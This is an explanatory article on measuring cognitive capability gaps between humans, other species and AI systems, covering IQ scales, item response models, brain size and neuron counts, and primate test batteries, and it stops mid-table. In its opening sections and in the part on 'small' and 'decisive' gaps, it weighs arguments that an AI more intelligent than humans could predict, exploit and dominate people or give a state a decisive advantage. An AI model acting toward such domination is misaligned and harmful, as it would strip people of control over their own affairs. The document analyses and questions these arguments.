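# Measuring cognitive capability gaps between species and AI systems, and whether small differences matter

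## What a capability gap is and why its size is disputed

A capability gap is the difference between what two individuals, species or AI systems can do across a stated range of tasks when they try. Psychologists use intelligence tests to estimate such gaps between people. Biologists compare species' brains and how well each species solves the same puzzles, and AI researchers compare how well AI systems answer questions and complete tasks. People use these estimates in a wider debate about whether a modest difference in ability is enough to give one side control over the other.

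Humans and chimpanzees have similar brains, but humans have far more power and largely decide what happens to chimpanzees. Some people infer that an AI only somewhat smarter than humans could come to dominate them in the same way. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* calls the analogy common and "pretty compelling", and cites its use by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. Others dispute the inference. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that the gap in understanding and technology is a step from zero to one, which cannot be repeated. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of weak points in the argument that advanced AI could destroy humanity, attributes human power to knowledge that people share and accumulate over time rather than to individual intellect.

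### Capability, score and power

The size of a capability gap is disputed partly because the word "intelligence" is ambiguous. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call it a slippery concept and split it into capability and power. Capability is what a system can do across a range of tasks when it tries. Power is the ability to change the world as one wants, and it depends on resources, numbers, tools and rights as well as on capability. Both differ from a score, which is the result on one test.

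Test scores can overstate or understate capability. In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe wrote a small Perl program that did relatively well on many IQ tests. In *On the universality of cognitive tests*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) treat such programs as the main argument against giving IQ tests to machines, since a programmer can write one that passes without any intelligence. They also discuss the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had lost his speech and communicated slowly through facial cues and a speech generator. This would have severely hindered him on a conventional intelligence test, but nobody would have taken a low score to mean he was bad at physics.

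Greater capability also doesn't always bring greater power. AI Impacts imagines Alice, a genius in the stone age, and Bob, an average person in 21st-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's advantage comes mostly from other people's intelligence. It also depends on his place in society, such as whether he has a job, whether he is a citizen, and whether anyone listens to him. Similarly, if an AI system did brilliant work but its owners kept the proceeds, most of the resulting power would belong to the owners.

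This does not refute the worry about AI. AI Impacts guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating with each other, which might make them more powerful than their individual intelligence would suggest. But anyone who argues from a capability gap to a power gap has to explain how one would lead to the other.

### What the numbers on a scale mean

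If two test-takers score 60 and 30, whether the first is "twice as good" depends on the type of scale. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) defined measurement as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules. He classified scales by which changes one can make to all their numbers at once while keeping the scale valid.

On an ordinal scale, such as Stevens's example of mineral hardness, only the order of the numbers has meaning. Minerals numbered 1, 2 and 3 could equally be numbered 1, 50 and 51, so the differences between the numbers don't measure how much harder one mineral is than another.

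On an interval scale, differences also have meaning. The scale allows any conversion of the form x′ = ax + b, where a is positive, such as Celsius to Fahrenheit. These conversions keep equal differences equal but can change ratios. For example, 20 is twice 10, but 20 °C and 10 °C convert to 68 °F and 50 °F, and 68 is not twice 50.

A ratio scale has a true zero, and its units can be converted only by multiplying by a constant, as from inches to feet. Length and weight are measured on ratio scales, so an object that is twice as long as another is twice as long in any unit. Temperature measured from absolute zero is also on a ratio scale, and by that measure the warmer day is about 3.5% hotter than the cooler one.

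Stevens placed intelligence between the ordinal and the interval. He said psychologists assess it on ordinal scales that "try to approximate interval scales", and they don't need to define zero intelligence. His 1959 table, as given in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists raw scores under "ordinal" and standard scores, with a question mark, under "interval". Statisticians have never much liked the scheme. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complain that its users neglect old criticisms and decades of work in data analysis. They object to its use as a guide to statistical practice, but whether one day is "twice as warm" as another still depends on the temperature scale.

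### What an IQ score is

An IQ score is a rank in disguise. A test publisher gives the questions to a large sample of people, called the norm group, and ranks them by their results, usually within age bands. The publisher then finds the point on a bell curve that corresponds to each rank and expresses it in standard deviations, the usual measure of how far members of a group spread around their average. Writing z for that number of standard deviations, most tests report

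IQ = 100 + 15z.

A score of 130 therefore means two standard deviations above the average, or better than about 98 people in 100.

The IQ scale's average of 100 and standard deviation of 15 are conventions. If test publishers had chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, people who now score 140 and 70 would score about 767 and 300. The ratio of their scores would rise from 2 to more than 2.5 with no change in either person, so "twice as intelligent" has no meaning on such a scale.

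The scale also has an upper limit. If a publisher could rank all eight billion living people, the top person would score about 195, and a more able mind would have no human rank to convert into a score. Real tests stop far lower because their norm groups contain only thousands of people.

A chimpanzee or an AI system has no norm group. If a researcher looks up an AI's raw result in the human table and reports an IQ of 130, this shows only that the system answered as many questions correctly as people with that score do. For a person, the score also supports guesses about other abilities, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others (psychologists call the statistical factor behind part of this pattern the general factor). The Perl program matched human scores but lacked the range of other abilities that tends to accompany them in people.

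"Human level" is not a fixed point either, so it cannot replace a norm group. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that AI is often compared with whichever people were easiest to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or online workers. The same AI result can therefore be above or below "human level" depending on which people took the test.

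### Whether mental ability is a quantity at all

A more radical doubt is whether cognitive ability is a quantity at all. Lengths are quantities because they add up, as when two rods laid end to end make a longer one. Grammar and kinship have structure but do not add up in this way, and being able to rank people by ability does not prove that ability comes in amounts. Michell (2000), in *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*, argues that whether a mental attribute is a quantity is an empirical question, and that psychometrics, the science of mental testing, never seriously tried to answer it. In his account, researchers should have tested for additive structure before building instruments, but they went straight to the instruments. He argues that Stevens's definition of measurement made this seem legitimate, because it counts any assignment of numbers by a rule as measurement.

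Michell's preferred test is additive conjoint measurement. If a person's ability and a question's difficulty have separate, additive effects on success, the ordering of results across people and questions must meet certain conditions. A researcher can check these conditions without first assuming that ability is a number.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, concede the charge of pathological science for the older theory of tests, which defines a "true score" as a person's average over endless imaginary repetitions, so no data can refute it. They deny the charge for item response models, which place people's ability and items' difficulty on one scale and predict the chance of a right answer from the difference. Analysts regularly reject such models when the answers do not fit. A poor fit could mean that the attribute is not a quantity, that the items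 draw on several abilities, or that the assumed curve relating ability to the chance of a right answer has the wrong shape, and the misfit alone does not show which. Borsboom and Mellenbergh respond that scientists never test a hypothesis in isolation, and that nobody calls the rest of science pathological for it. Michell (2004), in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, replied that he had accused psychometricians, not their models.

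Borsboom and Mellenbergh remark in passing that one item may be harder than another for very able people but easier for less able ones, for instance because the able people think of a more complicated answer than the tester intended. For comparisons across species or with AI, this is more troubling than the main dispute. It is a nuisance among humans but could be the normal situation between a human and a very different mind. If two test-takers differ widely in which items they find hard, no single number describes the gap between them. How serious this problem is for AI is an empirical question, and some of the evidence is encouraging. Romero and colleagues cite evidence that the errors of people and AI systems are correlated, given a good indicator of difficulty. On simple tasks such as addition and anagrams, the relationship between difficulty and AI success has the standard shape that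 item response models assume.

### The same gap on different tests

That shape is the logistic curve. In the simplest item response model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, a test-taker of ability a answers an item of difficulty d correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d)).

When ability equals difficulty the probability is one half, and that is how the model fixes an item's difficulty. Each further unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.7. (Elo ratings, the numbers for playing strength in chess, use a curve of the same kind, with an opponent in place of the item.)

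Take two test-takers whose abilities differ by exactly one unit, and give them five tests, each made up of items of equal difficulty.

| Test | Weaker: ability minus difficulty | Weaker: success | Stronger: ability minus difficulty | Stronger: success | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far too hard | −5 | 0.7% | −4 | 1.8% | 1 point |
| Hard | −2 | 12% | −1 | 27% | 15 points |
| Well matched | −0.5 | 38% | 0.5 | 62% | 24 points |
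| Easy | 1 | 73% | 2 | 88% | 15 points |
| Far too easy | 4 | 98.2% | 5 | 99.3% | 1 point |

The ability gap is the same in every row, but the score gap varies more than twentyfold. On the hardest test, scores bunch together near the bottom of the scale, which is called a floor effect. On the easiest, they bunch together near the top, which is called a ceiling effect. A researcher who gave only the hardest test or only the easiest would report that the two test-takers were practically equal.

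Ceiling effects are a constant problem in AI because systems quickly outgrow their tests. Romero and colleagues note that leading language models were scoring around 90% on broad academic benchmarks by late 2024. On a test of equally difficult items, a system that scores 90% and then gains one unit of ability moves up only to 96%. Some tasks also have a ceiling, however they are tested. In noughts and crosses, careful play always secures a draw, so no machine can do better than the best human players. AI Impacts calls the room for improvement above human performance "headroom". It suspects there is a lot of headroom in the domains that matter, but regards the question as open.

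The bottom row of the table also shows that a gap can be small on one scale and large on another. The two test-takers' scores are one point apart, but the weaker one makes more than twice as many errors. If each did jobs of a hundred steps, where every step was as easy as those test items and a single error ruined the whole job, the weaker would complete about 16% of them and the stronger about 51%. None of these figures is the real size of the gap, and which one is useful depends on whether the work can still succeed after a mistake.

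### "Small" and "decisive"

Whether a gap is small depends on the scale used to measure it and the standard it is compared with. The natural standard is the ordinary spread within a group, so a gap is small if it is no bigger than common differences between members of the same species or profession, say one standard deviation, or 15 points of IQ. Many warnings about AI concern larger gaps than this. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differences in opinion about AI risk, records six chains of reasoning, from four speakers, which argue that an intelligence gap would make AI uncontrollable. Its summary of the argument describes a "vastly more intelligent" entity that can predict and exploit people. Reaching the same conclusion from a slight advantage requires a further premise, either that slight advantages are enough or that they grow.

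A decisive advantage is large enough that its holder wins whatever the other side does. A chess player who wins nine games in ten has a large advantage but not a decisive one, because the opponent sometimes finds moves that work. No test score can establish that an advantage is decisive, because that depends on power and on how the other side can respond.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) applies the idea to states, warning that a very rapid improvement in AI could give one country a decisive advantage over its rivals. Some analysts fear that such a country could cancel an enemy's nuclear deterrent by finding and destroying its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees because he expects countermeasures that even a superintelligent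 AI would struggle to overcome. Other analysts think espionage would soon erase the advantage. If Fearon is right, even an enormous capability gap might not be decisive against an opponent with hidden submarines. Whether it is decisive depends at least as much on facts about oceans, sensors and missiles as on the AI's intelligence.

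## Comparing species by brain size and neuron count

No animal has a norm group, so biologists have often compared species by their brains instead. Brain mass is a ratio scale, so a human brain of 1,350 g is about three and a half times as heavy as a chimpanzee's 390 g in any unit. But nobody has a rule for converting brain mass into cognitive ability, and ranking species by mass alone would put elephants well ahead of people. An elephant's brain weighs 4.5 to 5 kg, according to *The elephant brain in numbers*, a study by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues.

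### The encephalization quotient

Larger animals usually have larger brains, and the traditional explanation is that a big body takes more nervous tissue to run. In the 1970s the psychologist Harry Jerison proposed a correction for this. He fitted a line relating brain mass to body mass across mammals, which predicts the brain of a typical mammal of any given size. The encephalization quotient, or EQ, is an animal's actual brain mass divided by that prediction. With both masses in grams,

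EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3)).

The formula predicts a brain of about 194 g for a 65 kg human. The actual brain weighs about 1,350 g, so the EQ is 7.0. For a 45 kg chimpanzee, the formula predicts 152 g and the actual brain weighs 390 g, so the EQ is 2.6.

*The elephant brain in numbers* explains that EQ became the favourite stand-in for cognitive ability because humans have by far the highest value. This is a poor reason to trust it, and its ranking of other animals is much less convincing. The African elephant scores 1.3, about the same as a camel, a walrus or a squirrel. EQ also misranks some primates. According to *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition*, it puts capuchin monkeys and gorillas in the reverse order of their cognitive ability.

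One problem with EQ is that body mass can change for reasons unrelated to cognition. A person who goes from 65 kg to 100 kg drops from an EQ of 7.0 to 5.2 without losing any cognitive ability. Jerison meant the formula for species averages, not individuals, but farmers can also lower the EQ of a whole population by making the animals heavier. *Brain Mass and Encephalization Quotients in the Domestic Industrial Pig (Sus scrofa)* (Minervini, Accogli and colleagues, 2016) reports an EQ of only 0.38 for adult pigs raised for meat.

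EQ also depends on the reference group. Humans score seven against mammals in general but only three against other primates. *Whatever you want*, a study of why research on primate brain evolution gives inconsistent results, reports that body size alone accounts for more than 90% of the differences in brain size among primates, so correcting for it leaves little variation to compare. If larger primates are also smarter, the correction removes much of what EQ is supposed to measure.

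### Counting neurons

Brains of equal weight can contain very different numbers of neurons, the cells that process information, so Herculano-Houzel and her colleague Roberto Lent developed a quick way to count them, called the isotropic fractionator. *All brains are made of this* describes how researchers break up preserved brain tissue in a salty detergent, which destroys the cells' outer membranes but leaves their nuclei whole. Each cell has one nucleus, so the researchers spread the nuclei evenly through a known volume of liquid, count those in a few small samples, and multiply to estimate the total number of cells. A stain that marks only the nuclei of neurons shows what share of the cells are neurons.

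| | Brain mass | EQ | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,350 g | 7.0 | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 390 g | 2.6 | about 25 billion (calculated) | fewer than 8 billion |
| African elephant | 4,500–5,000 g | 1.3 | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

The elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, but about 98% of them are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. Its cerebral cortex, the outer layer that handles much of planning and reasoning, has about a third as many neurons as a human's. Which species ranks first therefore depends on whether the count covers the whole brain or only the cortex.

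The chimpanzee figure of 25 billion neurons is the human count scaled down in proportion to brain mass. This is reasonable because neuron count rises roughly in proportion to brain mass in primates, including humans. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain has the mass expected of a primate with that many neurons. Its cortex has the expected volume and the expected share of the brain's neurons. The total number of neurons does stand out, at about three times that of a gorilla or orangutan, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*. On these measures a human has a scaled-up primate brain, and some researchers think the extra neurons are enough to explain our superior abilities. The counts alone can't establish that, because two brains with the same number of neurons can connect them differently.

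Whales are a more serious problem for the cortex count. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) counted neurons in the long-finned pilot whale by stereology, counting cells under a microscope in a systematic sample of thin slices. They found more than 37 billion in the cortex, over twice the human number. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* instead gives a prediction of only about 3 billion, based on fractionator counts in hoofed mammals, the whales' relatives. The two methods agree fairly well on other brains, so the difference in method does not easily explain a twelvefold disagreement. If the higher figure is right, either pilot whales are much more intelligent than anyone has recognized or the number of cortical neurons is a poor guide to intelligence across mammals.

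The number of neurons in the cortex also varies a lot between people. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, lists three studies that found averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. Within each study, some people had at least twice as many neurons as others. The lowest individual count was 7.2 billion, below the usual figure of 8 billion for a gorilla.

Birds are the clearest example of why brain mass can be a poor guide to neuron count. A raven's brain weighs about 14 g but contains roughly two billion neurons, more than twice as many per gram as a chimpanzee's. Comparing a raven with a monkey by brain mass therefore greatly understates the raven's neuron count.

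### Which measure predicts behaviour

A brain measure is useful for comparing minds only if it predicts what animals can do. Testing this across primates requires an estimate of each group's ability that doesn't rest on a single puzzle. Deaner et al. (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others*, pooled published results from many kinds of experiment, reasoning that a generally smarter primate should do better across unrelated situations. Some primates consistently outperformed others.

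In *Bigger is smarter*, Deaner, van Schaik and colleagues (2007) then checked how well eight measures of brain size predicted those estimates. Whole-brain size and neocortex size both predicted them well, but the measures that corrected for body size did not. The neocortex, which makes up most of the cerebral cortex, was no better a predictor than the whole brain. This surprised the researchers, since many people think of the neocortex as the thinking part.

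Deaner's explanation is that larger species are typically smarter. His co-author Carel van Schaik suggested that this may be because larger animals live longer and have more time to benefit from being flexible. Deaner cautioned against taking the result too literally. He said some correction for body size is probably necessary, because men have larger brains than women with no consistent difference in IQ, and because elephants and whales have larger brains than humans. His argument about elephants and whales is a bit circular, because it assumes they are not smarter than humans on the grounds that it is "hard for us to imagine that they are smarter than we are."

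A newer and much larger data set supports the main result. ManyPrimates researchers gave 421 primates from 41 species a memory test in which an experimenter hid food under one of three identical cups and the animal chose a cup after 0, 15 or 30 seconds. In *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates*, van Schaik, Jacobs and colleagues (2024) found that brain size predicted the scores but EQ did not. The relationship was borderline in the full sample, where many species had just a few subjects, but very strong among the 11 species with at least ten subjects each. In that group, tripling brain size was associated with about 12 or 13 more correct choices per hundred, on a test where guessing gives 33.

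It's less clear that the test measured memory. Larger-brained species did better even with no delay, when there was almost nothing to remember, and their scores fell just as fast as the others' as the delay grew. Van Schaik and colleagues suspect that paying attention was a large part of the task.

Outside the primates, the evidence is much weaker. In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues published tests of self-control in 567 animals from 36 species, including birds, rodents and elephants. *The comparative science of "self-control"* describes the two tasks. In one, the animal learned to find food in one place, then watched the experimenter move it, and failed if it searched the old place. In the other, the animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then swapped in a transparent tube, and the animal failed if it reached straight for the visible food and bumped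 into the wall. Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success, while the size of a species' social groups predicted little.

Primates were responsible for most of this apparently general pattern. MacLean's analysis found a significant correlation among monkeys and apes (p < 0.01) but none detectable among the other mammals (p = 0.71). A later reanalysis, *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, found that monkeys and apes were the only group to beat chance on the moved-food task. That comparison is fragile because it included only three bird species and one rodent.

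Later tests on birds further weakened the theory that brain size predicts self-control. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these birds matched great apes on the transparent tube, despite their far smaller brains. Neuron counts might explain this result, since crows and ravens have a lot of neurons for their size. But parrots also have densely packed brains, and they did markedly worse than crows on the tube, even though they are about as good as apes at waiting for a better reward. The title of the parrot study, *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?*, is a fair summary of the open question. *The comparative science of "self-control"* argues that MacLean's tasks capture only one narrow form of inhibition.

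Among primates, brain size predicts test performance fairly well, and clearly better than EQ does. No brain measure has a comparable record of predicting performance across more distantly related groups.

### Converting brain sizes into human standard deviations

Humans and chimpanzees are both primates, so brain size might at least be a way to measure the gap between them. Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, has proposed expressing that gap in the units we use for differences among people. He was responding to the impression that humans differ enormously from one another while mice are all much alike.

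The standard deviation of human brain size is about 10%. Shulman treats this as a proportion, so that each step of one standard deviation multiplies or divides brain size by 1.1. The number of steps between two species is then

ln(ratio of brain sizes) / ln(1.1).

A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Counting each factor of 1.1 as one standard deviation, the gap is ln 3 / ln 1.1, or about 12 standard deviations. On the same scale, a mouse is 74 standard deviations below us, with about 75 million neurons to a human's 85 billion. The most extreme person among eight billion would be only a little over six standard deviations from the average.

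These gaps are in brain size, which is only weakly related to test scores among people. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 86 studies with more than 26,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.24 in healthy people. They also reran the analysis in every way they considered reasonable, and the results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37. With a correlation of 0.24, someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average should on average score 0.24 standard deviations higher, or 3.6 IQ points. Applying the same rule to the species gaps makes them much smaller.

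| Correlation used | Chimpanzee: predicted gap | Mouse: predicted gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (brain size alone) | 11.5 SD | 74 SD |
| 0.37 (highest) | 4.3 SD, or 64 IQ points | 27 SD, or 410 IQ points |
| 0.24 (best estimate) | 2.8 SD, or 42 IQ points | 18 SD, or 266 IQ points |
| 0.10 (lowest) | 1.2 SD, or 17 IQ points | 7 SD, or 111 IQ points |

Shulman knew about the weak correlation, which he put at 0.3, and correctly replied that the mouse's gap would still be massive. His reply works less well for the chimpanzee, because its best estimated IQ is 58, which is low but within the human range (about one person in 350 scores lower). People with an IQ of 58 can usually hold a conversation, which no chimpanzee can do.

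The figures also depend on choices that the data don't determine. If we measure differences in grams instead of proportions, one standard deviation is about 135 g and the chimpanzee is only 7 standard deviations below the human average. An animal with no brain would be just 10 below on that scale, so the mouse's 74 comes from using logarithms. Using neuron counts instead of mass also changes the result. If people's neuron counts had a standard deviation of 20%, which is plausible given the wide ranges in the human studies, a threefold difference would be 6 standard deviations instead of 12.

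### Why a relation within a species can fail between species

The main problem, which better inputs would not fix, is that the correlation comes entirely from humans. Everyone in those 86 studies had a brain with human wiring, and nearly all of them had a long childhood and learned a language. A correlation among people can't show the effect of something they all have. If such things account for much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees, multiplying by 0.24 badly understates the gap. Leaving the correlation out is no safer, because that assumes a standard deviation of brain size corresponds to a full standard deviation of ability, which is clearly false among people. Both methods also extrapolate far beyond the data.

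Brain size can scale with body size very differently across species than within a species, so one relation is a poor guide to the other. Across mammals, a species with twice the body mass has a brain about 59% larger, going by Jerison's exponent of 2/3. Within primate species whose males are much bigger than the females, the exponent is only about 0.27, so doubling the body mass goes with a brain about 21% larger. Van Schaik and colleagues use this lower exponent to estimate how much brain an animal needs just to run its body. Their estimate for a human is little more than a gram.

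The relation can fail even between two groups of the same species. In a large sample of older adults, *Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence* found that men's cortical surface area was 1.27 standard deviations greater than women's. Surface area explained 2.7% of the variation in test scores, a correlation of about 0.16. This predicts that men would score about 0.2 standard deviations higher, but the actual difference was 0.12. There is little reason to trust the prediction between humans and chimpanzees if it is off by that much between men and women.

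Ravens fit the conversion even less well. They do as well as great apes on the transparent tube test, but Shulman's formula puts a raven 35 human standard deviations below a chimpanzee by brain mass and about 27 below by neuron count.

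## Giving apes, monkeys, birds and children the same tests

Brain measures are a poor guide to ability across distantly related species, so researchers have also compared species by giving them the same tests. The best-known set of tests is the Primate Cognition Test Battery, which the psychologist Esther Herrmann and her colleagues designed for apes and small children. Other researchers have since given versions of it to monkeys, lemurs, parrots and ravens.

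### How the battery works

The battery has 16 tasks. Ten are about the physical world and fall into scales for space, quantities and causality. The other six are about other individuals and fall into scales for social learning, communication and theory of mind (understanding what others see, want or believe).

In most tasks, an experimenter hides food and the subject chooses a container by putting a finger through a hole in a window. In the transposition task, for example, she puts food under one of three cups and then swaps that cup with another while the subject watches. In the noise task, she shakes the cups, and the one with food in it rattles. In the intentions task, which is social, she tries and fails to get at one of two cups, and the subject passes by choosing that cup. In the social learning task, she shows how to get food out of a tube, and the subject has to do it the same way.

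The score on each task is the share of trials the subject gets right. Each scale's score is the average of its tasks, and the score for the physical or social domain is the average of its three scales. A subject who picks at random is right half the time with two cups and a third of the time with three, so an animal that guessed throughout would score about 40% in the physical domain. Guessing helps less in the social domain, where most tasks require a particular gesture or action.

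### Toddlers and apes

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre in Africa and Indonesia. None of the subjects had seen the tests before, and each spent three to five hours on them over several days. On tests of physical cognition, children and chimpanzees both scored 68% and orangutans scored 59%. On tests of social cognition, the children scored 74%, the chimpanzees 36% and the orangutans 33%.

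Herrmann and her colleagues concluded that humans evolved special skills for communicating with and learning from each other, and that children use these skills to acquire their other abilities. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead in both domains. Tomasello and Moll (2010) also reject the idea that humans just have "more cerebral horsepower", and add that the scores showed no general factor.

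Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007) quotes *Science* as saying that the researchers chose children at an age when their physical skills are about the same as a chimpanzee's, which makes the matching physical scores less surprising. Older children would presumably have scored higher. The difference between the physical and social results is still informative, because the choice of age doesn't explain why the same children were so far ahead on the social tasks.

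However, each domain's average depends heavily on one task. In the physical domain, the tool-use task was a single trial of raking in food with a stick, which 74% of the chimpanzees and 23% of the children passed. Without it, the children would lead the domain by about 73% to 67%. In the social domain, the children scored 86% on social learning and the chimpanzees 10%. That task had only three trials but made up a whole scale, so it counted for a third of the social score and produced about two-thirds of the gap. Without it, the gap would fall from 38 points to 20.

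### Monkeys, lemurs and ravens

Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer tested baboons and macaques in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (2012) and found that they performed much closer to apes than expected. Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler extended the comparison in *The lemur baseline* (2020) to three species of lemur, whose ancestors split from those of monkeys and apes about 60 million years ago. The domain scores for monkeys and lemurs below are calculated from the published scale scores.

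| | Number tested | Brain volume | Physical score | Social score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children aged 2½ | 105 | – | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzee | 106 | 368 cm³ | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutan | 32 | 377 cm³ | 59% | 33% |
| Olive baboon | 5 | 167 cm³ | 60% | 44% |
| Long-tailed macaque | 10–13 | 64 cm³ | 56% | 37% |
| Ruffed lemur | 13 | 32 cm³ | 55% | 35% |
| Ring-tailed lemur | 26–27 | 23 cm³ | 50% | 35% |
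| Mouse lemur | 9–16 | 1.6 cm³ | 53% | 32% |

A chimpanzee's brain is about 230 times the size of a mouse lemur's, but the two species' social scores are only four points apart. Fichtel and her colleagues found no significant differences in the social domain among the seven non-human species. In the physical domain, chimpanzees outscored all three lemur species, while orangutans outscored only the ring-tailed and mouse lemurs.

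The size of the differences also varied by task. On the quantities scale, mouse lemurs scored 64% and chimpanzees 68%. On the transposition task, chimpanzees scored 70%, but the lemurs scored only 40–42%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. Brain size doesn't explain the transposition scores very well either, because baboons scored 73% and macaques 39%.

In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) adapted the battery for ravens, which use their beaks, and left out the tool-use task. They tested eight hand-raised ravens at four ages, though one bird soon stopped cooperating. By four months old, the ravens performed much like adult apes on every scale except space, but four parrot species did badly on the battery. One possible reason for the difference is that the two people who tested the ravens had also raised them.

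### Whether the battery can detect differences

The lemur result could mean either that primates' minds are much more alike than their brains, or that the test battery is too insensitive to detect how their minds differ.

Some evidence suggests that the species really are close. Each team copied the original procedure, changing little more than the size of the objects, so differences in method can't easily explain the result. Other experiments have found that lemurs can compare quantities about as well as monkeys. Even the tool-use gap may have little to do with understanding, as lemurs may fail with the stick because their grip is clumsy. They have never been seen using tools in the wild, but in the laboratory they can tell which of two tools will pull food towards them.

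The evidence that the battery is insensitive is stronger, and much of it comes from Fichtel and colleagues themselves. They point out that some fish and insects have number skills like those the battery measures, so equal scores on the quantities scale may show only that all these primates share a very common ability. They also suspect that animals don't try hard when random choices earn food so often. Marmosets and squirrel monkeys did better on a memory test when experimenters increased the number of choices from two to nine, even though this cut the chance of a lucky guess from 50% to 11%.

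Guessing also makes the relative differences between species look smaller than they are. Without the tool-use task, a guesser would score about 44% in the physical domain. The lemurs scored 55–60% and the chimpanzees 67%, so the chimpanzees were 23 points above guessing and the lemurs only 11 to 16.

Some of the tasks probably don't measure the abilities they are named after. Ring-tailed lemurs scored 84% on the intentions task, compared with 85% for children and 59% for chimpanzees. It would be surprising if lemurs understood human intentions as well as children do and much better than chimpanzees. Schmitt and colleagues note that an animal can pass by choosing the cup nearest the experimenter's hand. The gaze-following task, in contrast, can miss an ability that an animal has. Ring-tailed lemurs did not follow the experimenter's gaze, but other research has found that they follow the gaze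 of other lemurs.

With only five baboons and 13 ruffed lemurs, even fairly large differences could go undetected. Fichtel and her colleagues claim only that results on this battery show no clear link between brain size and ability, not that lemurs equal apes.

### The chimpanzee who beat the students

In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that a young chimpanzee called Ayumu was better than university students at remembering numbers. Five different numerals between 1 and 9 appeared at random places on a touch screen, and white squares covered them a fraction of a second later. The chimpanzee or student then had to touch the squares in ascending order of the numerals underneath.

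Ayumu got about 80% of trials right when he saw the numerals for only 210 milliseconds, barely long enough for a person to move their eyes once. None of the nine humans came close. Two other young chimpanzees also beat the humans, but Ayumu's mother, Ai, did no better than the humans at that speed. In *Primate Memory*, Matsuzawa (2021) proposes that our ancestors had a memory like Ayumu's but lost it as they evolved language.

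The comparison was flawed because Ayumu had practised and the humans had not. According to cogsci.nl, he practised in four sessions a day, five or six days a week. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, trained two people on the same task, and both matched him. In 2010 Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson trained two students, who did better than Ayumu. Collins (2024), in *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, recounts these results to correct his own post from twelve years earlier, which had declared the chimpanzee the winner.

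Those results show that people can match Ayumu with five numerals, but not whether they can with eight or nine. Matsuzawa says that no human has matched Ayumu's speed and accuracy with nine, even after a lot of practice. Roberts and Quillinan, in *The Chimp Challenge*, turned the task into an online game that attracted about 170 players. With five numerals shown for 210 milliseconds, 66 players came within 5% of Ayumu's score, though this version was a bit easier because it always used 1 to 5. With nine numerals, players succeeded on 75 of 2,347 attempts, and the best player got 18% right. Ayumu reportedly gets about 80% right with eight.

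This still isn't a fair comparison, because performance improved with practice and half the players completed 24 trials or fewer. The most any player completed was 3,382, so the game can't show how people would do after years of daily sessions. Roberts and Quillinan found some evidence against the idea that Ayumu has an advantage because knowing what numerals mean slows people down. Players did worse with colours, arrows and arbitrary symbols than with numerals, although these were also less familiar.

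Unequal practice can distort comparisons in either direction. It gave Ayumu a lead over humans that disappeared when the humans trained. Schmitt and her colleagues suspect that it also exaggerated the gap between apes and monkeys in earlier research, which often compared highly trained apes with untrained monkeys. In their own study, it may have hidden a gap, because the baboons had already taken part in experiments where they chose between two options.

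Even when practice isn't the problem, researchers can disagree about what a score means. In one experiment, chimpanzees searched closed boxes for food and had to remember which ones they had already opened. SEED Lab's *New study on chimpanzee working memory* quotes Christoph Völter, one of the researchers, as saying that the chimpanzees performed like seven-year-old children without extensive training. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022) reviewed the same experiment in *On the working memory of humans and great apes* and concluded that chimpanzees can hold about two items in mind, compared with about seven for adult humans. They put chimpanzees at the level of four- or five-year-old children.

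### Other distortions and the case for the method

Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart (2020), in *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, complain that researchers rarely check whether animal tests measure the abilities they are supposed to, as they routinely do for human tests. They review many ways in which something else can affect the scores. The main ones for comparisons with humans are these:

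| Source of distortion | How it shows in the scores |
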